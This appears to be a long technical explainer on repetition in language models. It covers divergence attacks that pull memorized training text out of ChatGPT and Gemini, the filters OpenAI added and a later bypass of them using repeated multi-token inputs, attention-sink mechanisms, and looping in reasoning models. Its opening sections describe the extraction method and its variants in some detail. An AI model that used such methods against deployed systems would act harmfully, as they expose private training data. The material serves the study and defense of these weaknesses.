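| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Random snippet | 0.852% |
| gpt-3.5-turbo | Random snippet | 0.02% |
| gpt-3.5-turbo | One word to repeat | about 3% |

The last figure follows from the team's finding that the repetition task raised the rate 150-fold. It is about three times the instruct model's rate, but the two models had different prompts, so the gap does not isolate the effect of chat training.

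### Why two tokens behaved differently from one

In gpt-3.5-turbo, only single-token words led to divergence. When the word had several tokens, the model either kept repeating it or replied that doing so would not be productive. The most effective single-token words produced more than 100 times as much training text as the least effective. Some words triggered divergence less often, and some led to less memorized text when it did happen.

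OpenAI did not provide token probabilities for the chat model, so Nasr and colleagues measured the probability of another repeat in the instruct model, using 40 different words. After about 250 repeats of a one-token word, this probability fell rapidly from 90 percent to below 0.1 percent. For words of two or three tokens, it was still above 99 percent after several thousand repeats.

The longer words therefore behaved much like the sentence loops that Xu and colleagues studied, while the one-token words did the opposite. Once the repeated word's probability is below 0.1 percent, it is almost certainly no longer the most likely token, so even greedy decoding, which keeps a sentence loop going, would stop repeating it.

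Length alone also can't explain the switch, because 250 copies of a one-token word caused it and several thousand copies of a two-token word, a far longer text, did not. The team could not explain why repeating a single token is unstable.

### Memorized text that ordinary prompts did not bring out

The chat model's rate of 0.02 percent on random snippets could mean that the model had memorized very little, or that its chat training kept memorized text out of its answers. To find out which, Nasr and colleagues took the 1,000 longest memorized passages that the chat model had produced after diverging, gave it each one without the last 50 tokens, and checked whether it supplied the missing part.

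The chat model completed 3.5 percent of the passages exactly and another 4 percent with at most five tokens wrong. The instruct model completed 75 percent of the same passages exactly, or 84 percent counting those with small errors.

The chat model had already produced every one of these passages, so it must have memorized even the ones it then failed to reproduce. The instruct model had memorized most of them too, although OpenAI probably tuned the two models on different data, so the passages likely came from their shared pre-training. Post-training had changed which contexts bring out the memorized text but had not erased it.

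The sample contains only passages that survived post-training, since any that post-training had erased could not have appeared in the diverged outputs. The result therefore shows that much memorized text remained, but some may also have been lost.

Second, the chat format required the model to answer a message containing the passage, so it could not simply continue the text. Its low score may come from this format, from a trained tendency not to recite, or from both. Nasr and colleagues also name both as possible causes in the 2025 version of the study.

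### The document-reset conjecture

The proposed explanation for the switch starts with how developers arrange pre-training text. To use their hardware efficiently, they join many documents into one long training example, with a special end-of-document token between them. Because consecutive documents are usually unrelated, a model learns to ignore everything before this token and start afresh.

Nasr and colleagues suspect that a long run of one token affects the model much like the end-of-document token, which OpenAI does not let users insert. The model would then ignore the user's request, the chat markers and the repetition itself, and start writing a new document.

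They could not look inside gpt-3.5-turbo, so they tested the idea on LLaMA 7B, a base model from Meta with public parameters. LLaMA's closest equivalent to the end-of-document token is its beginning-of-sequence token. The team gave the model long runs of a single token and recorded the attention query at each position in the last layer. They then compared each query with the query of the beginning-of-sequence token, using cosine similarity:

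$$\cos(a,b)=\frac{a\cdot b}{\lVert a\rVert\,\lVert b\rVert}$$

The value is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are perpendicular. As the run got longer, the repeated token's query quickly came to resemble that of the beginning-of-sequence token. This did not happen in ordinary text sampled from the same model.

The team argues that positions with such similar internal states should also lead to similar predictions, so that after enough repeats the model predicts what it would predict at the start of a text. This is plausible but doesn't strictly follow, because a query need not keep all the information in the hidden state. Two positions can therefore have similar queries and still lead to different next tokens. Comparing the predictions would test the claim more directly.

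A larger gap is that LLaMA 7B, the source of the evidence for a reset, diverged without producing training text. ChatGPT did leak training text, but outsiders could not measure its internal states. *Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models* (Yona, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) later traced the resemblance to specific neurons, but it still lists how training text leaks out as an open question.

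Nasr and colleagues suggest that gpt-3.5-turbo leaked so much training text because OpenAI may have trained it many times on the same data. In their tests on other models, more passes over the data made training text easier to extract. But repeated training can't explain the whole difference, because LLaMA 7B had also memorized text. When it was prompted with random snippets, 0.294 percent of its output tokens belonged to memorized passages.

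### What OpenAI changed, and what later models did

OpenAI's known countermeasures targeted users' requests. 404 Media, in *Asking ChatGPT to Repeat Words ‘Forever’ Is Now a Terms of Service Violation*, reported that ChatGPT had begun to flag requests to repeat a word forever as violations of its terms and content policy. Around the time the paper was published, OpenAI also started blocking inputs that repeated one token many times.

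The filter did not at first cover inputs that repeated sequences of more than one token. In *Bye Bye Bye*, an article from the file-storage company Dropbox, Breitenbach and Wood (2024) describe divergence in both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 after long inputs of this kind. They told OpenAI on January 24, 2024, and by January 29 the filter covered these inputs. OpenAI also added a time limit for very long requests.

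These results complicate the finding that only single tokens cause divergence. However, Breitenbach and Wood put the copies into the input, whereas gpt-3.5-turbo wrote most of them itself in the experiments by Nasr and colleagues. Breitenbach and Wood also have weaker evidence that the models had memorized the text, because they report a few outputs rather than a measured rate. In the GPT-3.5 example, the longest unbroken match with a program's documentation was 43 tokens, just short of the 50 that Nasr and colleagues required. GPT-4 produced a Bible passage that closely matched a published translation, although Nasr and colleagues report in the 2025 version of their paper that their own repetition method did not work on GPT-4.

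*Extracting Training Data from ChatGPT* distinguishes blocking an exploit from fixing the underlying weakness. A filter can stop one kind of request, but the model still has memorized text and can still diverge.

Nasr and colleagues later found the same weakness in a Google model, Gemini 1.5 Pro. In the tests reported in the 2025 version of their paper, it diverged in 44 percent of 3,750 attempts. Memorized passages made up 0.35 percent of the tokens in the diverged outputs and came from 23 documents.

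Google ran a similar test on its next models, using 125 different tokens, and published the results in the technical report *Gemini 2.5* (2025). The Gemini 2.0 Flash and Flash-Lite models diverged about 69 percent of the time and the Gemini 2.5 family about 59 percent. Divergence exposed little training text. The rate of memorized text after divergence was roughly 0.2 percent, and much of it was boilerplate code or web content. When a model did not diverge, it had often refused or misunderstood the task, so the divergence percentages depend on both how often a model takes on the task and how often it then stops repeating.

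### Did ChatGPT return to base-model behavior?

Nasr and colleagues believe that the diverged model escaped its chat training and behaved like a base model, writing typical internet text. Some of the evidence fits this well. Once it diverged, the model recited pre-training text that it almost never produced in normal use, and its trained disposition to answer as an assistant had no visible effect on the output.

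The loss of this disposition may not have caused the switch. The 2025 version of the study also covers 12 open models, and all of them diverged, including base models such as Pythia and LLaMA, which have no assistant training to lose. Something in the network that both kinds of model share must therefore make a long run of one token unstable. In ChatGPT, the assistant behavior broke down along with the repetition.

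The base models' output after divergence also seems to differ from ordinary base-model behavior. Pythia-1.4B and Pythia-6.9B went on to memorized text in less than 0.05 percent of cases, and LLaMA-65B in less than 0.14 percent. When they continued random snippets, about 0.5 percent of Pythia's output tokens and 0.8 percent of LLaMA-65B's belonged to memorized passages. The first figures are shares of cases and the second are shares of tokens, but each case contains many tokens, so the true difference is probably larger. If repetition simply made these models start a new document, they should recite memorized text about as often as usual. Part of the difference may come from the snippets, since a few words from Wikipedia may lead to more memorized text than starting a document with no text before it.

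The nonsense is also hard to explain as a clean return to the start of a document, where a base model normally writes something that resembles a web page. In one of Breitenbach and Wood's tests, GPT-3.5 received a long run of one token between two questions. It ignored the first question and, instead of writing text like that, repeated a single sentence until it reached the 16,000-token limit.

The evidence supports only the conclusion that long repetition of one token pushed gpt-3.5-turbo into an abnormal state in which it stopped behaving as an assistant and output some of its pre-training text. The model's parameters did not change while it was writing, and the same model would have answered normally in a new conversation. If the reset conjecture is right, the model's context, including the chat markers that normally make it behave as an assistant, stopped influencing its output.

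Two experiments could test this more directly. One would give the same repeated text to the base model behind gpt-3.5-turbo and compare its predictions with the chat model's. The other would prompt the chat model with only an end-of-document token and check whether it writes the same mixture of nonsense and memorized text. Outside researchers could not run either experiment because OpenAI had not released the base model and did not let users insert that token.

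## Attention sinks in Llama 2 and why repeated tokens trigger them

Outside researchers could not inspect the network behind ChatGPT, but Meta has released the parameters of its Llama models, which also stop repeating a token after enough repetitions. Yona and colleagues studied Llama 2 and attribute this mainly to the attention sink, a token that absorbs surplus attention and is usually the first in the sequence. When one token repeats many times, the network processes hundreds of later tokens as if each were the first.

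### What happens without the first tokens

Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023) introduced the term "attention sink" in *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*, while trying to let chatbots run indefinitely. Software normally stores the keys and values of all earlier tokens, so memory use grows with the conversation. Keeping only the most recent ones saves memory, but in their test it made Llama-2-13B much worse at predicting the text of a 65,000-token book. Perplexity was 5,158 when the store held the latest 1,024 tokens, but 5.40 when it held the first four and the latest 1,020.

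The content of the first four tokens hardly mattered, since perplexity was still only 5.60 after Xiao and colleagues replaced them with line breaks. They argue that because attention weights must sum to 1, any surplus attention has to go somewhere. Training easily settles on the first tokens because they are visible from every later position.

Suppose a sink holds 90 percent of the weight in one attention head. Deleting it leaves the other tokens' scores unchanged, but their weights must now sum to 1, so each becomes ten times as large. The head then passes on a lot of information from tokens it had barely used. Keeping the first four tokens prevents this. With those tokens kept, several models made stable predictions over texts of 4 million tokens, although they could no longer use tokens deleted from the cache.

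A sink can hold so much weight without distorting the result because its value vector is close to zero. If the sink's weight is $a$, the head's output is approximately

$$z_i\approx(1-a)\,\bar v_i$$

where $\bar v_i$ is the weighted average of the other tokens' values. With $a=0.95$, the head contributes only a twentieth of what it would contribute without a sink. *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* (2026) therefore describes the sink as an implicit gate, which can nearly switch a head off for a particular token.

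Researchers disagree about why this is useful. Barbero and colleagues argue that sinks prevent over-mixing. Every layer blends information from other tokens into each token's vector, and after many layers the vectors could become too similar to tell apart. A head that attends mostly to the sink adds little to the blend. *Attention Sinks* (2025) proposes that a sink tags the tokens that attend to it, so that later layers can treat them as a group. Tagging requires the sink's value vector to carry some information, so this explanation fits poorly with sinks whose value vectors are almost zero.

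### A few enormous numbers

Attention sinks occur together with massive activations, a term from *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024). For a short sentence, the hidden states of Llama-2-7B at a single layer contain about 40,000 numbers, and at most four of them are massive. The largest is around 2,600, while the median is 0.2. The massive activations always occur in the same two dimensions, at the first token and at the first period or line break. They appear abruptly in the second layer and stay nearly constant until layer 30.

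Sun and colleagues set these four numbers to zero at the point where they first appear. Perplexity became infinite, and average accuracy on five question-answering tests fell from 68.95 to 36.75 percent. Setting four numbers of ordinary size to zero did no harm. Replacing the massive activations with their average over 100 texts also did no harm, leaving accuracy at 68.94 percent. The network depends on these numbers, but they carry almost no information about the particular text.

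The first token's large hidden state draws attention by changing the direction of its key, not by making the key longer. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (Gu, Pang and colleagues, 2024) found that the first token's keys are shorter than those of other tokens. Before a layer computes keys, it rescales each hidden state to a standard size. The first token's hidden state has a few enormous entries, so rescaling shrinks all its other entries to almost nothing, and its key points in an unusual direction. Most other tokens' queries point in much the same direction, so the first token gets a high score despite its short key.

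Gu and colleagues also measured how common sinks are. They counted a head as having a sink if the first token received more than 30 percent of its attention on average, over texts of 64 tokens. By this measure, 92.47 percent of heads had a sink in the base version of Llama-2-7B, compared with 92.88 percent in the chat version. The figures were 99.02 and 98.85 percent for Llama-3-8B, and 97.49 and 88.34 percent for Mistral-7B, which showed the largest difference. Sinks develop during pre-training and post-training mostly leaves them in place, so a chat model also has any weakness that comes with them.

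### How a token becomes a sink

The first token differs from the others in several ways. It is often a special beginning-of-sequence token, it has its own position code, and it can attend only to itself, because a token cannot attend to later ones. *It's Not RoPE that Creates Sinks* (Kiya, Ohashi and colleagues, September 2026) tested these differences separately.

In Llama-2-7B, moving the beginning-of-sequence token to position 16 made it a sink there in 76 percent of heads. The ordinary word that now came first was also a sink, in 92 percent of heads, so the special token is sufficient but not necessary to create a sink. Removing the special token and giving the first token's key the position code of a later token did not substantially reduce the sink in any of the five models tested.

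Finally, they forced the token at position 16 to attend only to itself. The table shows how often it became a sink.

| Model | Heads with a sink at position 16, normally | When that token attends only to itself |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0.7% | 84.0% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.1% | 74.2% |
| Qwen2-7B | 0% | 50.9% |
| Pythia-1B | 0% | 47.0% |
| Mistral-7B | 3.7% | 15.1% |

Forcing this in the first three layers alone produced at least 90 percent of the effect. Kiya and colleagues propose that the lack of mixing is the decisive factor. Attention gives an ordinary token a blend of many value vectors, but a token that attends only to itself receives its own value vector unchanged.

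Yona and colleagues had already traced how Llama 2 uses this difference. In the first attention layer, a token's query is nearly perpendicular to its own key, so the heads give most of their attention weight to other tokens. The first token has no other tokens to attend to, so it attends only to itself. This changes its hidden state enough for a single neuron in the next feed-forward network to distinguish first tokens from all others.

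In the following layer, the mark activates a sink neuron, which writes very large values, called massive activations, into the token's hidden state. The keys that later layers compute from this hidden state attract attention throughout the rest of the network.

To test whether the sink neurons cause the large hidden states, Yona and colleagues set the neurons' output to zero. The hidden state of the beginning-of-sequence token shrank sharply. In texts with 1,200 repeats of a token, the repeated tokens' hidden states also shrank, so the same neurons enlarge both.

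More recent work supports parts of this circuit, but not the idea that every model uses it. Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, found that a single number in the input vector to one feed-forward network determines whether massive activations arise. The number's position in that vector is fixed for each model. By contrast, *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (2026) identifies several components behind GPT-2's sinks and notes that, for each component, there are other models that form sinks without it.

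### Why repetition imitates a first token

The simplest case is a text that contains only copies of one token. In Llama and most other current models, position codes affect queries and keys but not values, so every copy starts with the same value vector $v$. Whatever weights the attention layer assigns, they sum to 1, and the average of identical vectors is the same vector:

$$z_i=\sum_{j\le i}\alpha_{ij}\,v=v$$

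A first token receives exactly this output, so the 500th copy leaves the first attention layer with the same hidden state as the first copy. The next layer then also receives identical inputs, and the same argument applies. Gu and colleagues prove that the copies stay identical through the whole network, so such a network cannot count them.

Unlike Llama 2, GPT-2 adds a position vector to each token before the first layer, so copies of the same token have different values. In GPT2-XL, 62 percent of heads still had a sink on the first token when the text consisted of one repeated token.

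In practice, something comes before the repetition, such as an instruction and chat markers. Let this prefix have $k$ tokens, and let $n$ copies of one token follow. Let $s$ be the lowest attention score among the copies, and let $\Delta$ bound how far any prefix token's score exceeds it. In the softmax function, the prefix then contributes at most $k\,e^{s+\Delta}$ and the copies at least $n\,e^{s}$. The factor $e^s$ cancels, so the prefix's share of the attention, $P$, satisfies

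$$P\le\frac{k\,e^{\Delta}}{k\,e^{\Delta}+n}$$

This share shrinks as the text grows, an effect called dilution. The table shows the largest share that a 20-token prefix can keep.

| Copies (n) | Δ = 0 | Δ = 2 | Δ = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 16.7% | 59.6% | 91.6% |
| 450 | 4.3% | 24.7% | 70.8% |
| 1,000 | 2.0% | 12.9% | 52.2% |
| 4,000 | 0.5% | 3.6% | 21.4% |

Doubling the length of the prefix doubles the number of copies needed to reach a given limit, while raising $\Delta$ by 1 multiplies it by about 2.7. In Llama 2's first layer, a token's attention scores for its own copies are low, which makes $\Delta$ larger and may be why the model tolerates hundreds of repeats. These limits are upper bounds on the share, and the real share can be much smaller. How quickly models stop following an instruction in practice has to be measured separately.

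If $\bar v$ is the average value of the prefix tokens, the last copy receives the output

$$z=P\,\bar v+(1-P)\,v$$

The last copy's output differs from $v$ by at most $2rP$, where $r$ is the length of the longest value vector, so as $P$ goes to zero, the output approaches what it would be if the token stood alone. Yona and colleagues extend the result to networks with many layers. Each layer can magnify a small difference only by a limited factor, so a difference that vanishes after the first layer also vanishes after the last.

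They also measured the first step in Llama 2. They repeated "cat", "dog", "the" and "bla" 500 times each after a short prefix, and compared the output of the first attention layer with its output for the same word alone. The two outputs came visibly closer within the 500 repeats.

The theorem supports part of Nasr and colleagues' document-reset conjecture for ChatGPT. After enough repeats, the network processes the latest copy like the start of a text that opens with the repeated word instead of a special token. If the convergence were complete, the network would make the same next prediction as for a document containing only that word.

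That would not obviously lead to nonsense. But the theorem covers only the prediction directly after a copy. Once the model writes a different token, that token can attend to hundreds of copies that all resemble first tokens. Ordinary training text contains nothing similar, which may explain why the output is often incoherent.

### How many repeats it takes

Yona and colleagues report how many repeats each of four models needed before the repeated token became a sink.

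| Model | Type | Repeats needed | Sink neurons identified |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-1-7B | Base | 450 | 1 |
| Llama-2-7B | Base | 1,000 | 2 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Assistant | 4,000 | 2 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | Assistant | 1,200 | 2 |

Long repetition makes the hidden states abnormal in both base models and assistants. This is further evidence that it disturbs the underlying network, whatever character the model was simulating. The table does not pair any assistant with its own base model, so it can't show whether post-training changes the number.

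Repeating "Another", "bit" or "dust" created no sinks in Llama 2. The dilution bound applies to these words too, so they may need more repeats than the test included, or the first layer may mark them more weakly. The other three models also had sink neurons, but their first attention layers worked differently from Llama 2's.

### Removing the false sinks

If the false sinks cause the divergence, preventing them should stop it. Yona and colleagues wrote a patch that records the sink neuron's activity at the second token of the prompt, where it is normally low, and holds the neuron at that value for every later token, both in the prompt and in the text the model generates. The first token keeps its sink, but no later token can acquire one through that neuron.

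In their examples, the patch reduced the divergence. This is the most direct evidence that sinks cause the change in behavior, because the experiment that switched the neurons off measured only the size of the hidden states. However, Yona and colleagues show only a few outputs and do not measure how often the patch works. They also ran the patched models on five standard tests of knowledge and reasoning, and the table gives the changes in percentage points.

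| Test | LLaMA-1-7B | Llama-2-7B | Mistral-7B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | +0.12 | +0.97 | −0.83 |
| HellaSwag | −0.02 | +0.01 | −0.48 |
| TruthfulQA | −1.83 | +0.24 | −1.11 |
| WinoGrande | 0.00 | +0.08 | −0.48 |
| ARC | +0.26 | −0.18 | −0.51 |

Yona and colleagues consider these changes negligible. The changes have no consistent direction for the Llama models, but Mistral did slightly worse on all five tests, so the patch may slightly impair it.

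The circuit does not explain why ChatGPT produced training text. In an example from Yona and colleagues, Pythia-12B wrote a paragraph about 3D printing after 50 repeats of "as". The paragraph resembles a web page in the model's public training data, but the wording is different, so it would not count as memorized by the standard of Nasr and colleagues. A model that knows about 3D printing could also write such a paragraph without memorizing any page.

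### Whether repetition creates sinks or removes them

Gu and colleagues seem to report the opposite result. When they gave Llama-2-7B, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B 64 identical tokens, the share of heads with a sink on the first token fell from more than 92 percent on natural text to zero. Strange input alone does not explain the drop, because between 75 and 91 percent of heads in these models still had a sink when the 64 tokens were random.

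The two findings describe the same state with different measures. When all copies have identical hidden states, they all have massive activations, so the first one has no advantage. Gu and colleagues prove that, among $t$ copies, no single token's weight can exceed

$$\frac{e^{2\xi}}{e^{2\xi}+t-1}$$

where $\xi$ is a limit on the size of the attention scores. This is the dilution bound for a prefix of one token, with $\Delta=2\xi$. If the weight is spread evenly over 64 copies, each receives about 1.6 percent, far below the 30 percent that counts as a sink.

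Yona and colleagues looked instead at hidden states and at how much attention the repeats attract compared with ordinary words. By these measures, every copy is a sink. But attention weights sum to 1, so hundreds of copies absorb the attention together, and each receives far less than a single first token normally does.

Kiya and colleagues observed both effects in one experiment. With 64 identical tokens, none of their five models had a sink on the first token, while Llama-3.2-3B had massive activations at every position. They then replaced one of the first three tokens with a different word. In Llama-3.2-3B, massive activations then appeared only before the replacement, and the first token was a sink again in 69 to 80 percent of heads. The effect was similar in Llama-2-7B and somewhat weaker in Qwen2-7B. In Mistral-7B the first token was a sink in at most 16 percent of heads, and in Pythia-1B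 in fewer than 1 percent.

One distinct word was enough to preserve the difference in texts of up to 256 tokens. Any real prompt contains several different words before the repetition starts, and the repeats have to dilute this prefix until it no longer affects the average. This is consistent with the much higher numbers that Yona and colleagues report.

The underlying loss of distinction between positions also occurs in Qwen3-4B, a newer model. *Attention Needs to Focus* (2026) reports that when the input is one repeated token, the model's hidden states, queries, keys and values become nearly uniform across positions, and every position behaves like a sink.

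### Models designed without sinks

Developers want to avoid sinks partly because the massive activations that accompany them make it harder to compress a model by storing its numbers at low precision. The format must cover values of both 0.2 and 2,600. Most designs proposed to avoid sinks give an attention head another way to contribute nothing.

One option is to add 1 to the denominator of the softmax function, a variant called softmax-off-by-one. If $s_{ij}$ is the scaled score that token $i$ gives to token $j$, the weight becomes

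$$\alpha_{ij}=\frac{\exp(s_{ij})}{1+\sum_{w\le i}\exp(s_{iw})}$$

Softmax-off-by-one lets all attention weights be close to zero when all scores are very low. Alternatively, the same trainable token can be put at the start of every training text, so that it becomes a dedicated sink. Xiao and colleagues trained 160-million-parameter models with each design, along with an ordinary model, and measured their perplexity when predicting text from the first token and the latest 1,023. Perplexity was 18.49 for the ordinary model, 19.90 with softmax-off-by-one and 18.01 with the dedicated token. With four initial tokens, all three scored about 18, so the softmax-off-by-one model still depended on early tokens.

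Gu and colleagues gave each head an extra trainable key with a value vector fixed at zero. The sink moved from the first token to this key, massive activations disappeared, and the model's predictions were as good as before. They also replaced softmax with a sigmoid, which computes each weight independently, so the weights need not sum to 1. In models with 1 billion parameters, this reduced the share of heads with a sink from 45 to 2.5 percent and made predictions only slightly worse.

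A third approach is gated attention, which *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* (2026) describes as letting heads suppress their own output directly. Kiya and colleagues cite Alibaba's Qwen3-Next and OpenAI's gpt-oss as recent models whose developers have tried to reduce sinks or massive activations.

A model without sinks might still be vulnerable to repeated tokens. Softmax-off-by-one adds a constant 1 to the denominator, but the contribution of the copies grows with $n$, so the output still approaches $v$. A gate can make that output smaller, but it doesn't help the network tell the copies apart. Yona and colleagues likewise say that their own patch does not remove the basic vulnerability of Transformers to repeated tokens. With sigmoid attention, the output instead keeps growing with the number of copies. Making a sigmoid-attention model repeat one token several thousand times would help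 separate the effect of sinks from that of averaging.

### Why sentence loops become more stable

Repeating one token eventually makes another copy unlikely, but most of the sentence loops that Chen and Wang measured kept getting stronger, even in much longer texts.

Repeating a sentence dilutes attention to the prompt, just as repeating a single token does. If a ten-token sentence occurs 100 times after a 20-token prompt, the prompt shares attention with 1,000 other tokens, as it would with 1,000 copies of one token. The formula for the prompt's maximum share of attention is the same in both cases because it depends on the attention scores, not on whether the value vectors are identical.

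Unlike a single repeated token, a sentence loop makes attention average the value vectors of different words, and this average does not match the value vector of any one word standing alone. Nothing therefore leads the network to mark these positions as first tokens, so self-reinforcement can continue.

The same reasoning may explain why words made of two tokens did not cause divergence in the ChatGPT experiments. The two tokens' value vectors alternate, and their average differs from either one. However, Yona and colleagues also produced sinks with other inputs, so exact repetition of a single token is not required.

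Sentence loops also hold more firmly in larger models, according to *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2026). At low temperature $t$, the chance of leaving a loop during one copy is approximately

$$e^{-B/t}$$

where $B$ is the smallest lead that the loop token's raw score has over its strongest rival anywhere in the repeated span. In the Pythia family, the median lead rose from 3.0 in the model with 70 million parameters to 4.8 in the one with 1 billion. At a temperature of 0.5, these leads correspond to a chance of leaving of about 1 in 400 and 1 in 15,000 per copy.

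Temperature strongly affects sentence loops. In GPT-2, the median chance of staying in a loop throughout a 320-token test was 89 percent at a temperature of 0.31 and 6 percent at 0.75.

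## Reasoning models that repeat themselves while working on a problem

Reasoning models write long traces, so a sentence loop has many chances to start. These traces also contain useful repetition, such as restating the problem, rechecking a step or starting over. At low temperature, this repetition can turn into a loop, so most developers of these models recommend a fairly high temperature.

*Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (Pipis, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often nine open reasoning models looped on the 60 problems of the 2024 and 2025 AIME, a US high-school mathematics contest. Each model wrote 20 responses per problem at each of six temperatures from 0 to 1, with a limit of 30,000 tokens. A response counted as looping if the same sequence of 30 tokens appeared at least 20 times. A looser rule, ten tokens appearing ten times, flagged 49 percent of QwQ-32B's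 greedy responses instead of 4 percent. But nearly all of the extra cases that the researchers inspected were harmless, such as an algebraic expression that the solution needed repeatedly.

The table gives the loop rates at temperature 0, which is greedy decoding. Most of these models learned by distillation, in which a "student" model trains on text written by a "teacher" model.

| Model | Teacher | Responses with a loop |
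|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | DeepSeek-R1 | 76% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | DeepSeek-R1 | 49% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | DeepSeek-R1 | 37% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | DeepSeek-R1 | 54% |
| OpenThinker3-1.5B | QwQ-32B | 30% |
| OpenThinker3-7B | QwQ-32B | 10% |
| QwQ-32B | none | 4% |
| Phi-4-reasoning | OpenAI o3-mini | 43% |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | as above, plus reinforcement learning | 45% |

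Looping became rarer as the temperature rose and largely disappeared at the higher settings. Within each family, smaller models looped more. QwQ-32B, the teacher of the OpenThinker3 models, looped in about 4 percent of responses. A student that had learned the teacher's probabilities exactly would loop at the same rate, so the smallest student's 30 percent rate must come from something it failed to learn.

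Harder problems also led to more loops in most models. OpenThinker3-1.5B looped in 51 percent of greedy responses on the problems that were hardest for it, compared with 13 percent on the easiest. The two Phi-4 models looped more on easy problems. They often found the answer and then repeated sentences such as "We'll produce answer in plain text" until they reached the length limit, and they found the answer more often when the problem was easy.

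### When an easy step beats a hard one

One problem in the test pairs twelve letters into six alphabetized words and asks for the probability that the last word contains G. OpenThinker3-1.5B counted the pairings correctly, then endlessly restated that the letters in each word are in alphabetical order. Pipis and colleagues cut the trace just before the final loop and had both OpenThinker3-1.5B and its teacher continue it with greedy decoding, five times each. OpenThinker3-1.5B looped every time, and the teacher never did. At a temperature of 0.7, 34 of the teacher's 50 continuations contained an idea that advanced the solution, compared with 1 of the student's 50.

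The proposed explanation is that the student learned the easy step better than the hard one. Suppose the teacher restates a fact with probability $p$ and otherwise takes the correct next step. Restating is easy to imitate, but the correct step differs from problem to problem. If the student cannot tell which of $n$ possible steps is correct, its average training loss is

$$-p\ln q_0-\frac{1-p}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ln q_i$$

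where $q_0$ is the probability it gives to restating and $q_i$ the probability it gives to step $i$. The loss is lowest when $q_0=p$ and every $q_i=(1-p)/n$. The easy action keeps its full probability, while the hard steps have to share the rest. With $p=0.3$, restating becomes the most likely single action as soon as there are three steps to choose from, and greedy decoding then picks it every time. The teacher would have moved forward 70 percent of the time.

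Pipis and colleagues call this risk aversion and reproduced it in a small path-finding task. A start node connects to a root, where five paths branch off, one of which leads to the goal. Each training example contains the graph's connections, the start and the goal, and a walk between them. At every node, the walk moves toward the goal with probability 0.7 and jumps back to the start with probability 0.3. The only difficult choice is at the root, because every other node has just one way forward.

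A Transformer with 85 million parameters, trained only on this task, behaved much as the formula predicts. If it cannot identify the right path at the root, each of the five paths gets a probability of 0.14, less than the 0.3 for jumping back. Under greedy decoding, the model went back and forth between the start and the root and reached the goal in only 5.48 percent of tests, compared with 20 percent expected from picking a path at random. When the paths were shorter, the model learned to choose correctly at the root, and the loops almost disappeared.

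### Making the same mistake again

Another trace suggests a different cause. While counting eight-digit numbers divisible by 22, OpenThinker3-1.5B made an error, ran into a contradiction and started over. It moved forward through the problem on each new attempt, but repeated the same error about five more times.

To study this, the researchers changed the walk so that nothing at the root was hard to learn. The teacher now picked one of the five paths at random, followed it to the end, and returned to the root if it had missed the goal. A perfect student would give each path a probability of 0.2 at every visit to the root. The trained model's probabilities were slightly off and tended to err in the same direction each time. Its most likely choice stayed the same from one visit to the next 80 percent of the time.

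The model may have copied its own earlier choice, but that can't be the whole explanation, because the second most likely choice, which greedy decoding never takes, also stayed the same in 60 percent of cases. Under greedy decoding, the model took its most visited path almost 12 times per walk on average and reached the goal in only 44 percent of tests. The errors were so small that every positive temperature tested raised the success rate to about 99 percent.

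Raising the temperature is therefore enough to fix loops that come from small errors. At temperature 1, the model's walks were as long as the teacher's, about 30 tokens. It works less well when the model has not learned the right step. Pipis and colleagues also trained a model on walks that sometimes tried a wrong path before finding the right one. At temperature 1, this model needed 67.4 tokens on average, compared with 24.6 for a perfect learner. It reached the goal in 72 percent of tests, while a perfect learner would almost always succeed. Random sampling gets the model away from the root, but the model still has to guess which path to take. Similarly, the OpenThinker3 students rarely looped on the contest problems at high temperatures, but they still wrote much longer responses than their teacher.

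### One looping example in a thousand

Neither of these mechanisms explains why a loop gets stronger. In the path-finding task, the probability of jumping back to the start did not rise as the loop continued, but in the two real traces, the probability of the most likely token rose toward 1 once the final loop had started. Xu and colleagues measured the same self-reinforcement in ordinary sentences.

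Pipis and colleagues produced this rise by changing 0.1 percent of the training examples for the risk-aversion task. In those examples, they replaced the normal walk with one that only went back and forth between start and root. The probability of jumping back then rose toward 1 as a loop continued. At a temperature of 0.2, the average number of returns to the start increased from 6 to 34, and the share of successful walks fell from 20 to 10 percent.

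A short calculation shows why so few examples are enough. A trip from start to root and straight back has a probability of 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21 in a normal walk and 1 in a looping example. Five such trips raise the odds that the text is a looping example from 1 in 1,000 to about 2.5 to 1 in favor. A perfect predictor would then give another return a probability of about 0.8. The model continues the loop because, in its training data, a text that has looped this often usually keeps looping.

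The amount of looping data needed depends on the task. In the version with correlated errors, looping examples had to make up 1 percent of the training data to raise the average probability of the most visited path from 0.21 to 0.80 by the tenth visit. Pipis and colleagues suggest that a few highly repetitive documents in pre-training could have the same effect on a real model. This is plausible, since ordinary text collections contain such documents, but nobody has removed them from a large model's training data to see whether self-reinforcement disappears.

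### Loops of digits and loops of sentences

Testing reasoning models on contest problems reveals only some of their loops. *Circular Reasoning* (Duan, Pang and colleagues, 2026) introduced LoopBench, a set of 700 problems written with the help of GPT-5 to provoke loops. Some require long calculations, such as a square root to hundreds of decimal places. Others are puzzles with many dependent steps, such as working out which of 30 people in a circle are lying. The instructions forbid skipping steps. R1-Distill-Qwen-7B looped on 62 percent of these problems, compared with 6.67 percent of the 2025 AIME problems under the same settings.

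Duan and colleagues distinguish numerical loops, in which digits repeat for more than 500 tokens, from statement loops, in which whole sentences recur. The table shows the rate of each on LoopBench at a temperature of 0.6, with top-p sampling and a mild repetition penalty.

| Model | Type | Numerical loops | Statement loops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B-base | Base | 20.6% | 1.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | Reasoning | 18.9% | 10.4% |
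| Qwen3-14B-base | Base | 20.6% | 0.2% |
| Qwen3-14B | Reasoning | 22.0% | 5.4% |
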